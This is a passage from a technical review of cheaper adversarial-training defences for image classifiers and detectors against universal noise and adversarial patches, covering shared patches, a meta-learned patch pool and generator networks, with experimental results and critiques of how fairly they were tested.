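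$$\rho^{(1)} \ge \rho^{(2)} \ge \rho^{(4)} \ge \dots \ge \rho^{(d)} \ge \rho_{\text{uni}}.$$

The group losses $\rho^{(s)}$ lie between the image-specific and universal losses compared earlier, because an attacker with two small groups can always use the same perturbation on both. Each is therefore an upper bound on the universal loss $\rho_{\text{uni}}$, and the bound gets tighter as the groups grow. With a tighter bound, the network loses less clean accuracy from resisting tailored attacks that no universal perturbation could match.

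Grouping saves no compute compared with image-specific training, because each attack step still runs all $d$ images forward and backward through the network before averaging their gradients. Mummadi and colleagues measured 189 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 with or without groups. Grouping does save time compared with defences that run a proper universal attack, two of which took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds per epoch.

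Sharing a patch also changes which loss the attack should maximize. The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so an attack can raise the average by greatly increasing the loss on one image while the network still classifies the others correctly. Mummadi and colleagues cap each image's loss at $-\log 0.2$, about 1.6. Once the probability of an image's true class drops below 0.2, the attack can raise the average only through the other images. Shafahi and colleagues independently added a cap and found that it made their universal attack on an ImageNet network more successful.

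Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the smallest noise limit at which their universal attack made a network misclassify 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network with 93.3% clean accuracy had a limit of 14.9 colour levels. Fine-tuning with groups of 64 raised the limit to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, or to 44.1 at about 90% clean accuracy. Image-specific training gave a limit about 5 levels lower at equal clean accuracy. Groups of 8 did no better than no groups, and groups larger than 64 helped little more. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, groups of 32 raised the limit from 8.4 to 25.6, while clean accuracy fell by 5 points.

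These gains are modest when the baseline is plain image-specific training, and they were measured with short attacks of 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, though the ImageNet steps used batches of 10,000 images. The training attack took only four or five steps from random noise. Larger groups make those few steps less effective, because the images pull the shared perturbation in different directions. The chain of inequalities holds only for true maxima, so it gives no guarantee here. The method also discards its perturbations after each batch, so later attacks can't build on earlier ones.

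### Both methods against patches

Metzen and colleagues tested both ideas on Tiny ImageNet by training against 24×24 patches on 64×64 images, with five networks per method. They then ran universal attacks of 2,500 steps in four variants:

- From random pixels.
- From a real photograph, cropped or shrunk to the size of the patch. The attack tries many photographs and starts from the one that already does most damage.
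- With a low-frequency filter, which removes fine detail from the patch. This limits the attacker's choice of patches, but it can make the optimization better behaved and the result stronger.
- Carried over from earlier in training. After every epoch, the attack restarts from the most damaging patch found in previous epochs. This catches old patches that still work but that a fresh search no longer finds.

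The accuracy of the network trained with a single shared patch fell from 41% against attacks starting from random pixels to 9% against attacks starting from photographs. Shared adversarial training and ordinary image-specific training, each with five attack steps, both ended at 6% accuracy under their worst attack. Each used six times the compute of normal training, compared with twice for the single patch, but they were no more robust. The robustness of shared training was also as easy to overestimate as that of image-specific training, because attacks starting from random pixels greatly reduced accuracy with only a few combinations of step size and momentum.

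Against the gradient-free Patch-RS search, the single-patch network scored 26.7%, the network with shared training 25.5%, and the one with image-specific training 22.9%. An undefended network scored 4.8%, so the training did make it harder for the search to find a damaging patch. A tester who relied on Patch-RS would report a gain of around 20 points for each method, but most of that gain disappears under the strongest gradient attacks.

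### Why one moving patch is not enough

A patch that starts from random pixels and takes small gradient steps can reach only the damaging patterns near its path, though many others exist. Metzen and colleagues argue that a classifier probably has at least one locally optimal patch per class, the pattern that most strongly suggests that class, which would mean at least 200 on Tiny ImageNet. The network trains on one patch at a time and learns to ignore it. The patch then shifts to a similar pattern that still raises the loss, so the training attack never has to move to a different kind of pattern.

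The patches that fooled these networks support this account, because many looked like objects. A patch with the texture of a fire salamander made the single-patch network classify an image as a fire salamander, and others made a network trained with shared patches label a chimpanzee as a ladybug or an orange. A crop of a photograph is much closer to such patterns than random pixels are. The single-patch network had become robust around the noise-like patches it trained on, and the random-start test searches the same region.

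The same problem occurs in a milder form with faint noise. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found that one universal perturbation harms some classes far more than others. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy on every class except birds. They reimplemented Shafahi and colleagues' method, whose code was not public, and changed it to keep one perturbation per class. This adds almost no compute because each image still carries only one perturbation and all the gradients come from the same backward pass. The change raised accuracy under universal noise from 88.5% to 93.0% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and from 81.3% to 90.4% for a larger network on ten ImageNet classes.

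Extra perturbations helped even with the same single gradient step per batch, so lack of variety accounts for at least part of the weakness, and too few steps cannot be the only cause. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) had increased variety in another way, by training the classifier against all past perturbations instead of only the latest. Metzen and colleagues' own method keeps a pool of patches and scored 56.9% against Patch-RS.

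Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for detectors in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. For five rounds, they alternated between optimizing one patch against a YOLOv10 person detector and retraining the detector on that patch. They then tested each detector with newly optimized patches. Across all pairings of detectors and patches, the patches lowered AP by an average of 10 points more than plain grey squares did. Training on three patches per round and keeping the old ones restored only part of the lost accuracy.

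### How fair was the patch test?

Metzen and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they ran the older methods as settings of their own code. Their test therefore compares the ideas more than the published methods, and some of the settings may have disadvantaged the older ideas. They acknowledge that they did not tune the training step sizes much, although they tuned the attacks carefully for every network.

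The step size probably matters most for the single patch. Shafahi and colleagues moved each pixel by $\varepsilon$, half the width of the allowed range. In their experiments, these large sign-based steps gave more robust networks than steps proportional to the gradient. Metzen and colleagues used a step of 0.01 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so a black pixel needed at least 100 batches to turn white. Relative to the allowed range, their step was fifty times smaller. Larger steps might have let their patch take on a wider range of patterns, though it would still have been a single patch.

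For shared training, Metzen and colleagues put all 128 images of a batch in one group, which leaves only one patch per weight update. Mummadi and colleagues had used at least two groups per batch on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. The step size of 0.2 was large enough for five steps to take any pixel to any colour. A deliberately unfair comparison seems unlikely, because Metzen co-authored the shared method. Shared training scored 6%, about the same as ordinary training, so better tuning would have a large gap to close.

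The same team repeated the test with image-wide noise of up to 20 colour levels, the kind of attack that universal adversarial training was designed to resist. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five networks. The last column uses, for each network, the attack that lowered its accuracy most.

| Training | Clean | Random start | Photograph start | Low-frequency | Carried over | Worst |
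|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Image-specific, 5 steps | 48 | 33 | 26 | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Single perturbation | 46 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 17 | 17 |

Both methods gave real protection here, and the single perturbation came within four points of image-specific training with a third of the compute. The large gap between random and photograph starts also disappeared. One likely reason is that faint noise keeps every perturbation within a small range around zero, whereas a patch can take any colour, so far more patterns can go unseen in training. The carried-over attack still lowered the single-perturbation network's score from 23% to 17%, so some old perturbations kept working after new searches no longer found them. Shared training has no score on this task because Metzen and colleagues found no stable settings for it.

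An accuracy of 17% is far below the 92% that Shafahi and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10. The two figures do not contradict each other, because Tiny ImageNet has twenty times as many classes, the noise was two and a half times as strong, and the attacks were longer and better tuned. Universal noise has remained a problem for low-compute fine-tuning. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) fine-tuned six classifiers on a small share of their training data. Average accuracy under universal noise was 29.5% after fine-tuning with untargeted PGD examples. It was 47.6% after fine-tuning with a fixed set of ten universal perturbations, even though the defender knew the attacker's target class.

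A single shared patch did better on a narrower task. Metzen and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector to find traffic lights, with a 64×64 patch that covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a light. Without a defence, patches that started from random pixels cut mean AP from 41 to 9. With a single shared patch in training, mean AP stayed at 40 against patches that started from random pixels, but fell to 29 against those that started from image crops and to 26 when the attack used the low-frequency filter. The damage came from false detections, since the detector still found as many real lights as before. This task has only four classes and a far smaller patch, so there are probably fewer distinct weaknesses for one patch to miss.

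## A pool of patches updated along with the model

Training with a single shared patch reuses progress from earlier batches but exposes the model to only one pattern at a time. Metzen and colleagues designed meta adversarial training to keep that progress and add variety. The method stores a pool of 1,000 patches, starts each attack from one of them, and saves part of the improvement. On Tiny ImageNet, their classifiers kept 53% accuracy under the worst universal patch, compared with 9% for training with a single patch and 6% for shared and image-specific training.

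The name comes from meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a few gradient steps can solve any of a family of related tasks. Here each task is to find a damaging patch for the current weights and image. The method uses Reptile, a simple meta-learning algorithm that takes a few gradient steps on one task and then moves the starting point part of the way towards the result.

### The algorithm, step by step

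Before training starts, the algorithm fills the pool. Each entry has three parts:

- **A stored patch $\Xi$.** This begins as a training photograph shrunk to 24×24 pixels.
- **A target class.** The algorithm goes through the 200 classes in turn, so each class gets five patches, and the starting photograph shows the target class.
- **A step size $\alpha$.** The algorithm draws it once, between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, with every factor of ten equally likely.

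Each patch keeps the same target and step size, and only its pixels change. Without fixed targets, many patches might exploit the same weakness. Using a range of step sizes also adds variety, since large steps search widely and small ones make fine adjustments.

Training then repeats the following steps for each image $x$ with true label $y$:

1. **Choose a patch.** Draw $F=5$ entries from the pool at random, each with a random position in the image. Run one forward pass for each and keep the patch and position with the highest loss.
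2. **Attack.** Copy the stored patch $\Xi$ to a working patch $\xi$. Take $K=5$ attack steps, each moving every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that makes the target class more likely, and clip the result to valid colours.
3. **Update the model.** Paste $\xi$ onto the image and change the weights so that the model gives the true label.
4. **Update the pool.** Move the stored patch a quarter of the way to the attacked one and put it back:

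$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi, \qquad \sigma = 0.25.$$

Step 1 is also a crude position search, because each draw pairs a patch with a new position. That position stays fixed through the attack and the weight update. Using one image and one position throughout makes the gradients less noisy, but the working patch partly overfits to that image. Metzen and colleagues expect little overfitting with ten or fewer attack steps.

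Each image in a batch of 128 has its own draws and its own attack. If several images get the same stored patch, step 4 uses the average of their attacked patches.

### One update in numbers

Take a patch with a step size of 0.02 and follow three of its pixel values through one update:

| Pixel | Stored value | Direction of the five steps | Attacked value | New stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
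| A | 0.50 | up, up, up, up, up | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.40 | up, down, up, down, up | 0.42 | 0.405 |
| C | 0.97 | up, up, up, up, up | 1.00 (clipped) | 0.9775 |

The model trains on the attacked values, which include the full effect of the five steps. The pool keeps only a quarter of each change. Pixel A moves five times as far as pixel B because its gradient always pointed the same way, while pixel B's gradient kept changing sign.

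Suppose a second image in the batch drew the same patch, and its attack pushed pixel A down to 0.40. The average of 0.60 and 0.40 is 0.50, so the stored value does not change. Averaging tends to cancel changes that help against only one image, so the patch accumulates changes that help against many. Attacks on individual images can therefore produce a good starting point for universal patches.

### Why the starting patch matters more than the number of steps

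Five steps of size $\alpha$ can move a pixel by at most $5\alpha$. Half of the step sizes in the pool are below about 0.003, so they can change a pixel by at most about 0.016, or four colour levels out of 255. An attack this short that starts from random pixels would end with a patch that still looks like noise.

With a pool, small changes to a patch add up across attacks. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images and training lasts 75 epochs, so the average stored patch starts 7,500 attacks and receives 37,500 attack steps. If every step went in the same direction, even a patch with the smallest step size could cross almost the whole colour range. The number of steps varies between patches because those that do more damage are selected more often in step 1.

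Each of those steps uses one image, so the average patch receives 37,500 forward-backward passes during training, about a quarter of the 160,000 in one universal attack on a finished model. These passes remain useful only because the weights change slowly, so five steps may be enough to adapt an old patch to the current weights.

The single-patch method is the special case of the pool method with one patch in the pool, one draw, one attack step with no target class, and $\sigma=1$. The pool update becomes $\Xi\leftarrow\xi$, so the stored patch moves one full step along the sign of the gradient. Shafahi and colleagues apply the same update to their single perturbation. The match is exact for batches of one image. Larger batches give slightly different results, because Shafahi and colleagues take the sign of the average gradient, while the pool method averages patches that have each followed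 the sign of their own gradient.

A single step moves the stored patch towards whatever does more damage immediately. When the attack takes five steps, the later gradients come from points further along the attack, so the stored patch moves towards places that a short attack can reach and exploit. Metzen and colleagues therefore expect meta-learning to produce stronger patches than updating the patch and the model together.

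### What it costs

Each weight update takes $K+1$ forward-backward passes, as in ordinary adversarial training, plus $F$ forward passes to compare the draws. With only one draw, these extra passes are unnecessary. The pool update is a weighted average and takes almost no time. The pool also needs little memory, since 1,000 patches of this size contain about 1.7 million numbers.

If a backward pass again takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, one weight update takes 3 units of compute in normal training, 18 in adversarial training with five attack steps, and 23 with the pool. The measured training times are proportionally closer. On one Tesla V100 graphics processor, normal training took about 11 hours and the pool method took about two days, one hour more than adversarial training with the same number of steps.

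Based on the number of passes, five draws should have added about 13 hours. Metzen and colleagues do not explain the gap between this estimate and the one-hour figure. The draws may run much faster than the number of passes implies, as Wu and colleagues' position trials did, or that figure may describe the version with a single draw.

The method therefore takes more than four times as long as normal training and saves no computation compared with ordinary adversarial training. It saves computation only compared with running a full universal attack before every weight update. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the method as needing minimal additional computation, which is true only for someone who already planned to use adversarial training.

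### Which economies cost the most robustness

Metzen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and trained five networks for each version. The table shows average accuracy in percent under the four kinds of universal attack described in the previous section. The last column averages each network's accuracy under the attack that damaged it most, so it can be lower than all the others. The compute column gives multiples of normal training, again counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

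| Version | Compute | Clean | Random start | Photograph start | Low-frequency | Carried over | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.7× | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 | 55 | 53 |
| No target classes | 7.7× | 58 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| Stored patch fully replaced ($\sigma=1$) | 7.7× | 58 | 57 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| One draw ($F=1$) | 6× | 58 | 53 | 53 | 50 | 52 | 48 |
| One attack step ($K=1$) | 3.7× | 58 | 55 | 53 | 53 | 46 | 45 |
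| Pool started from random pixels | 7.7× | 58 | 56 | 32 | 26 | 52 | 23 |

Filling the pool with random pixels instead of photographs causes the largest loss, lowering the worst-case score by 30 points, and saves no compute. The patches still have 200 different targets and receive just as many attack steps. The resulting network does well against attacks that start from random pixels but badly against those that start from photographs or use the low-frequency filter. The single-patch network has the same weakness in a more severe form. The thousand patches all begin as noise and probably stay in a similar region, particularly those with small step sizes.

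Of the changes that save compute, cutting the attack steps from five to one seems to offer the best trade-off. It roughly halves the compute and lowers the worst-case score by eight points, to 45%, which is still five times the score of the single-patch network. Cutting the draws from five to one lowers the score by five points. In theory this saves about a fifth of the compute, but if the measured one-hour overhead applies to the full method, it saves hardly any time. Using more than five draws would waste compute, because robustness was no better with ten.

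One step and one draw with a full pool of photographs would take the least compute of any combination, twice that of normal training. Metzen and colleagues do not give a score for this combination on Tiny ImageNet.

The one-step version does worse than the full method only under the carried-over attack. Without that test, its lowest score would have been 53%, the same as the full method's. The versions without target classes or with $\sigma=1$ also look at least as good as the full method until the carried-over attack lowers their scores to 50%. Some old patches still work against each of these three versions. With $\sigma=1$, a plausible reason is that each attack completely replaces the stored patch, so the model gets less practice against its earlier form. The carried-over attack is therefore the most informative of the four for someone trying to save attack steps.

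### Pool or photographs?

The ablations don't fully explain why the method works. Image-specific training, which starts every patch afresh from random pixels, scored 6%. A pool that also started from random pixels scored 23%, and a pool that started from photographs scored 53%. No experiment started each attack afresh from a photograph without saving the patch afterwards, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point difference between the two pools depends on having a pool. If most of it came from the photographs, the method could be simplified by dropping the pool.

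Training with pieces of ordinary photographs in place of adversarial patches doesn't seem to be enough to protect a model against patch attacks. Metzen and colleagues also trained a network with CutMix, which pastes pieces of other training images onto each picture, but universal patches still made it label a chimpanzee as a pop bottle, a bucket or a police van.

The step sizes also favoured the pool. Image-specific training drew a step size for each image from the same range as the pool, 0.0001 to 0.1. That range suits a patch that improves over thousands of attacks, but a patch that starts from noise and gets only five steps needs large steps. In half of the image-specific attacks, no pixel could change by more than about four colour levels, so the network spent much of its training on patches that were nearly random noise. The 6% score therefore probably understates what image-specific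 training can do with the same compute, though it is hard to say by how much.

The pool's score looks more reliable. No tested combination of starting patch, filter, step size and momentum pushed average accuracy below 50%. The gradient-free Patch-RS search left accuracy at 56.9%, higher than the strongest gradient attacks did, so there is no sign of gradient masking. Patches made for other networks did not transfer to this one, at least in the examples that Metzen and colleagues show. The method also kept its lead at other patch sizes, up to almost 40×40 pixels, or 39% of the image, although the training patches covered only 14%.

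Clean accuracy rose from 55% with normal training to 59% with the pool. Under its worst patch, the network was only two points less accurate than an undefended network on clean images. The pool accounts for only part of the gain in clean accuracy, since image-specific and shared training also raised it, to 57% and 58%. This suggests that covering part of each image reduces overfitting whatever the patch contains.

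That benefit disappeared when Metzen and colleagues tested faint noise over the whole image. Clean accuracy fell to 48%, but the pool's worst-case score of 39% was still nearly twice that of image-specific training. Starting the stored perturbations from random values did no obvious harm in this test. The pool was the less robust method early in training and moved ahead only later, so stopping early to save compute could remove much of its advantage.

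### Ten patches for a traffic-light detector

Metzen and colleagues also tried the pool on their traffic-light detector. Its dataset, Bosch Small Traffic Lights, has only four classes, so they reduced the pool to ten patches. They resized every training image to 1280×704 pixels and placed one patch on it at a random position. The default version started its pool from random pixels, drew once from the pool per image and took three attack steps, so each weight update required four forward-backward passes.

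The test attacks ran for 4,000 steps on batches of four images. They covered four step sizes, four strengths of low-frequency filter and three loss functions. One of those loss functions ignored false detections, so that the attack would concentrate on making the detector miss real lights. The table gives mean AP, and every detector scored 41 on clean images:

| Training | Compute | Random start | Photograph start | Low-frequency | Worst |
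|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1× | 9 | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| Single shared patch | 2× | 40 | 29 | 26 | 26 |
| One patch, one step, $\sigma=0.25$ | 2× | 40 | 21 | 17 | 17 |
| Ten patches, one step | 2× | 40 | 31 | 27 | 27 |
| Ten patches, three steps | 4× | 39 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Ten patches from photographs, three steps | 4× | 38 | 39 | 39 | 38 |

When patches start from random pixels, all five defended detectors score between 38 and 40, and the most robust one scores lowest. With the low-frequency filter added to the attack, their scores range from 17 to 39. A tester could easily miss this difference, because the filter weakens the attack on the undefended detector, raising its score from 9 to 16. A tester who compared the defences using the attack that worked best on the undefended detector would have concluded that the training that used the least compute was good enough.

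As with the single shared patch, the damage to the detectors trained with a pool came almost entirely from false detections. The detectors still found at least 42% of real lights, compared with 45% to 47% on clean images. The false detections often looked like traffic lights, which may explain why the filter works so well here. The filter removes fine detail, so the attack has to use smooth areas of colour, and a small traffic light on camera is little more than smooth areas of colour. Many filter settings caused false detections, whereas attacks that started from image crops succeeded with only a few settings.

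On this task, the extra attack steps mattered more than the extra patches. A pool of ten patches with one step scored 27, barely above the 26 of a single shared patch. Using three steps raised the score to 35 but doubled the compute, and starting from photographs added three more points without extra compute. With photographs, attacks from different starting points all converged on similar red and cyan patterns, which did not fool the detector. The patches also stopped changing well before the attack ended, so a longer attack of the same kind would probably not have found anything more.

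The version with one patch, one step and $\sigma=0.25$ scored 17, well below the 26 of the single shared patch, which uses $\sigma=1$. This does not fit the account that Metzen and colleagues give, in which every part of the method is essential because the score falls as the settings approach those of the single shared patch. Saving only a quarter of each step seems to have lowered the score when there was only one patch and one step, perhaps because the patch then changed too slowly to keep up with the model. The two versions also chose their step sizes differently, so $\sigma$ may not be the only cause. Either way, partial updates appear to help only in combination with several steps.

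### Untested conditions

All of these scores are for universal patches, and Shafahi and colleagues' single-perturbation training had given much less protection against tailored attacks. Training with a pool may do better because it tailors the patch to each image for five steps, but Metzen and colleagues did not measure this. Their classifier also worked only on 64×64 images. The pool size should grow with the number of classes, which would mean around 5,000 patches for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Storing those would be easy, but six forward-backward passes per update on full-size photographs would take a lot of compute.

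The patches in these tests changed position but not angle or lighting. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues studied how much this matters with *REAP* (2022), a benchmark that renders patches onto 14,651 real road signs to match the angle and lighting of each photograph. Attack success in simpler simulations poorly predicted success in REAP, where existing attacks failed on most images. The adversarially trained detectors in the study stopped the attacks almost completely. If that also holds for traffic lights, the differences between low-compute and high-compute training may be smaller for printed patches than for digital ones.

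Other attacks on traffic lights could be harder to resist. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed a patch directly under every light in the image and optimized it to make the detector read red as green. They tested ordinary YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 detectors on four datasets, and the Bosch images were the easiest to attack. Their patches are two to three times as wide as the light, or 22 to 33 pixels for an average light in the Bosch dataset. That is smaller than the 64×64 patches used in training, but a randomly placed training patch would rarely land right beside a light, and each training image contained only one patch.

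No independent group appears to have attacked a model trained with this method. Li and colleagues left the method out of their comparison of detector defences because they considered it hard to adapt to detectors, and they estimate that the compute it needs would grow with the number of objects. The traffic-light experiment avoided this by using one patch per image, however many lights the image contained. Code for the Tiny ImageNet experiments is public but was last updated in January 2021, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

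## A generator network that supplies the patches

A generator network turns random numbers into a new patch with one forward pass. One update to its weights can improve every patch it produces afterwards, whereas a pool stores finished patches and improves each one separately. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020), in *Vax-a-Net*, used a generator to make already trained classifiers resistant to patches. They considered ordinary adversarial training impractical for this because existing methods took several minutes to optimize one patch. Their generator makes one in under a second.

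### Training two networks in turn

The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make realistic fakes while a second network learns to detect them. Vax-a-Net replaces the second network with the classifier. Its goal is to produce a classifier that the generator cannot fool, rather than a good generator, which is usually the goal of a GAN.

The generator $G$ receives random noise $z$ and a target class $c$, and outputs a 64×64 image. The training code cuts this to a circle, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the photograph, rotates it by up to 45 degrees and pastes it at a random position. Each photograph gets its own noise, target class and placement. With $A$ again as the pasting operation and $J$ as the usual classification loss, the generator minimizes

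$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{c,z,x,t,l}\big[J(f(A(G(z,c),x,l,t)),\,c)\big].$$

This loss is low when the classifier $f$ gives the patched photograph the label $c$. The gradient of the loss flows back through the classifier and the pasted patch to the generator's weights.

Gittings and colleagues first froze the classifier and trained the generator alone for 500 epochs, until about 80% of its patches produced their target label. They then updated the two networks alternately on every batch. With $\tilde{x}$ standing for the photograph after pasting, the classifier minimizes

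$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\big[J(f(\tilde{x}),\,y) + J(f(x),\,y) + \lambda\, J(f(w),\,c)\big],$$

where $y$ is the true label, $w$ is a clean photograph of the target class, and $\lambda=2$.

- The patched term teaches the classifier to give the true label despite the patch.
- The clean term keeps it from losing accuracy on ordinary photographs.
- The target-class term closes a loophole. A classifier could defeat every "potpie" patch by never answering "potpie", so training also includes real potpies.

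The classifier's learning rate was 5,000 times smaller than the generator's. It therefore changed slowly, which probably helped the generator keep up.

### What a batch costs

Updating the generator takes one forward and one backward pass through both the classifier and the generator. Judging by its layer sizes, the generator needs about 0.4 billion multiplications per patch, compared with nearly 20 billion per photograph for a VGG-19 classifier, so the generator's passes add only about 2%. If each term of the classifier's loss uses a full batch, updating the classifier takes three more forward-backward passes. The total is four, compared with $K+3$ for a $K$-step attack with the same loss, or 28 when $K=25$.

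The generator therefore takes about as much compute as a one-step attack. Shafahi and colleagues' alternating method also uses one attack step per batch, but on a single perturbation. Training the generator beforehand adds little compute. Gittings and colleagues show patches up to epoch 2,500. Over those epochs, the initial stage runs for 500 epochs at one pass per batch and the next stage for 2,000 at four passes, so the initial stage accounts for about 6% of the passes.

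The whole defence took two to three hours on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor. At 2,500 epochs in three hours, each epoch lasted about four seconds, so it must have covered far fewer than ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. Gittings and colleagues did not time adversarial training with a $K$-step attack, so the two methods can be compared only by their number of passes. Their "several minutes" is the time needed to optimize a universal patch until it converges, which few people would attempt for every batch.

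### New patches against the finished classifiers

Gittings and colleagues defended three ImageNet classifiers, then optimized new patches against each finished network, using 1,000 steps and five restarts. This is an adaptive attack, though they do not say how they combined the restarts or whether they tuned the step size. The table gives results in percent for patches made with Brown and colleagues' method. A "target hit" means the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted.

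| Classifier and patch area | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Target hits, undefended | Target hits, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 10% | 4.1 | 41.0 | 91.0 | 5.3 |
| VGG-19, 25% | 0.6 | 14.7 | 99.0 | 38.5 |
| Inception-v3, 10% | 6.8 | 51.3 | 88.0 | 4.7 |
| Inception-v3, 25% | 1.4 | 23.5 | 97.9 | 33.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, 10% | 9.3 | 60.7 | 88.4 | 0.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, 25% | 2.3 | 35.0 | 94.9 | 18.0 |

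The defence was much better at blocking the attacker's chosen label than at preserving the right one. With patches covering 10% of the image, the defended VGG-19 gave the target label for only 5.3% of photographs but another wrong label for about 54%. Its error on clean photographs was 27.5%. Hiding part of the object explains less than half of the increase in error, because the defended network still classified 64.2% of photographs correctly when the patches had been made for the undefended VGG-19.

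Every test patch was meant to produce a particular label, so the accuracy figures probably overstate resistance to an attacker who would accept any mistake. The ten target classes were also among those the generator had used in training. Gittings and colleagues did not test patches that target ImageNet's other classes, which an attacker could also choose.

Clean accuracy rose from 69.2% to 72.5% for VGG-19, from 77.0% to 77.2% for Inception-v3 and from 78.8% to 80.3% for Inception-ResNet-v2. VGG-19's accuracy on the ten target classes rose from 61.6% to 90.8%, probably because the target-class term exposed it to those classes far more often than to the rest.

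Gittings and colleagues tested transfer only from an undefended network to the defended version of the same network, where the patches produced the target label at most 4.6% of the time. They also photographed a printed "potpie" patch 126 times on or near objects of 47 classes. The undefended VGG-19 labeled 84 of the photographs "potpie" and nine correctly, while the defended one labeled five "potpie" and 71 correctly. The published attack success rates, 90.3% and 6.6%, leave out photographs that received any other label. Over all 126 photographs, the rates are 67% and 4%.

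Gittings and colleagues conclude that the networks' robustness is real and not a result of masked gradients. This fits their results, because new patches did more damage than old ones, as expected when an attack can use the gradients. A gradient-free attack, or one that started from real photographs, would have been a stronger test.

### A generator that looks at the image

Vax-a-Net's patches have to work on any photograph. Li and Ji's generator instead takes the photograph as input and outputs a patch pattern and where to place it, so one pass also replaces the search for a position. It produced patches for 470 faces in 2.8 seconds, about 40 times faster than 50 steps of PGD.

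Li and Ji also trained classifiers against this generator, updating the two networks in turn. Accuracy was 94.9% under the 300-step eyeglass attack, 94.6% under the 1,000-step sticker attack and 53.2% against patches covering 5% of an ImageNet photograph. These scores are about 9, 4 and 3 points higher than those Li and Ji got when they retrained Wu and colleagues' exhaustive-search defence. None of these tests searched each image for its weakest position, although the generator had learned to make that kind of attack.

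Although the generator produces patches quickly, training with it may have taken more compute than training with a 50-step attack. Li and Ji trained the face classifier against the generator for 1,000 epochs, compared with 30 for normal training. If each batch updated each network once, every image went through about 2,000 forward-backward passes. Thirty epochs with a 50-step attack would have taken 1,530 passes per image. Li and Ji report no training times, and training with a 50-step attack might also need more than 30 epochs. A generator saves compute overall only if it does not need many more epochs than the attack it replaces.

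### Why generators repeat themselves

GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output whatever noise it receives. Vax-a-Net's loss allows this and even favours it. Let $\ell_c(p)$ be the average loss of a patch $p$ aimed at class $c$, over all photographs and placements. For a fixed classifier,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell_c(G(z,c))\big] \;\ge\; \min_p \ell_c(p).$$

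A generator reaches the minimum if it ignores $z$ and always outputs the best patch for $c$. With ten target classes, a perfectly trained generator could therefore end up supplying only ten different patches at a time, whereas Metzen and colleagues' pool holds a thousand. The classifier might then learn to resist those ten and little else.

Generators in related work have produced repetitive attacks. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), an early proposal to train classifiers on generated attacks, a generator learned to add nearly the same perturbation to every image. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021), a generator of chat replies found one pattern that fooled the opposing network in most conversations, which made adversarial training inefficient and left that network less robust.

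Vax-a-Net limits collapse mainly by generating patches for different target classes, because a patch for one class rarely works for another. The classifier's updates also force the patches to change during training. The supplement by Gittings and colleagues shows only one patch per class at each of five points in training, so it does not show whether different noise produces different patches for the same class.

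Gittings and colleagues also varied the number of target classes from one to 50. As classes were added, accuracy under attack stayed about the same and target hits mostly rose slightly. The exception was large patches on the two Inception networks, where training on very few classes gave worse protection. They take this as a sign that variety helps, but it is weak evidence.

Other researchers have built variety into the generator's training, mostly for faint noise:

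- Mopuri and colleagues (2018) added a diversity term to the loss alongside the term for fooling the classifier.
- Jang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, gave the generator random input and applied it repeatedly. They reported more robust classifiers on two datasets of small images than earlier one-pass generators gave.
- Baytaş and Deb (2021), in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, argue that training both networks on classification loss alone produces weak perturbations. Their generator instead tries to make the classifier's internal features for attacked images differ from those for clean ones.

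Applying the generator repeatedly uses up some of the compute it saves. A patch attack in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) uses a safeguard that takes less compute, a penalty that keeps each generated patch close to a chosen starting image. The penalty may prevent meaningless patterns, but by itself it would hold the patches near one image, and training needs varied patches.

### Detectors, segmentation and larger generators

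A generator can also produce weaker patches because it is too small or has not trained enough. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks time-series classifiers, includes a theorem that bounds the gap between a generator's attack and the best possible one, based on how closely the generator can approximate the best perturbations and how much optimization remains. The theorem assumes a frozen classifier, but the classifier keeps changing during adversarial training, so the generator always has some optimization left to do.

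Vax-a-Net's approach gave object detectors little protection against newly optimized patches. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2021), in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, trained detectors against patches that cause false detections. A defended Faster R-CNN had a mean AP of 41.4 on clean images and 33.1 under patches made for the undefended version. Newly optimized patches cut it to 5.6, compared with 3.9 for the undefended detector. Across the five detectors, mean AP for boxes under newly optimized patches ranged from 4.4 to 14.9.

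The defense protected against only a narrow range of attacks, even among old patches. When the attack produced its patches through an untrained network, which gives them a different texture, the defended Faster R-CNN scored 9.7 instead of 33.1. Gittings and colleagues suspect that their generator did not supply enough different attacks, and say possible causes include too little training and a poor choice of optimizer. Resolution may also have mattered, since the generator made 64×64 patches, while the test patches were 300×300 pixels and could hold much finer detail.

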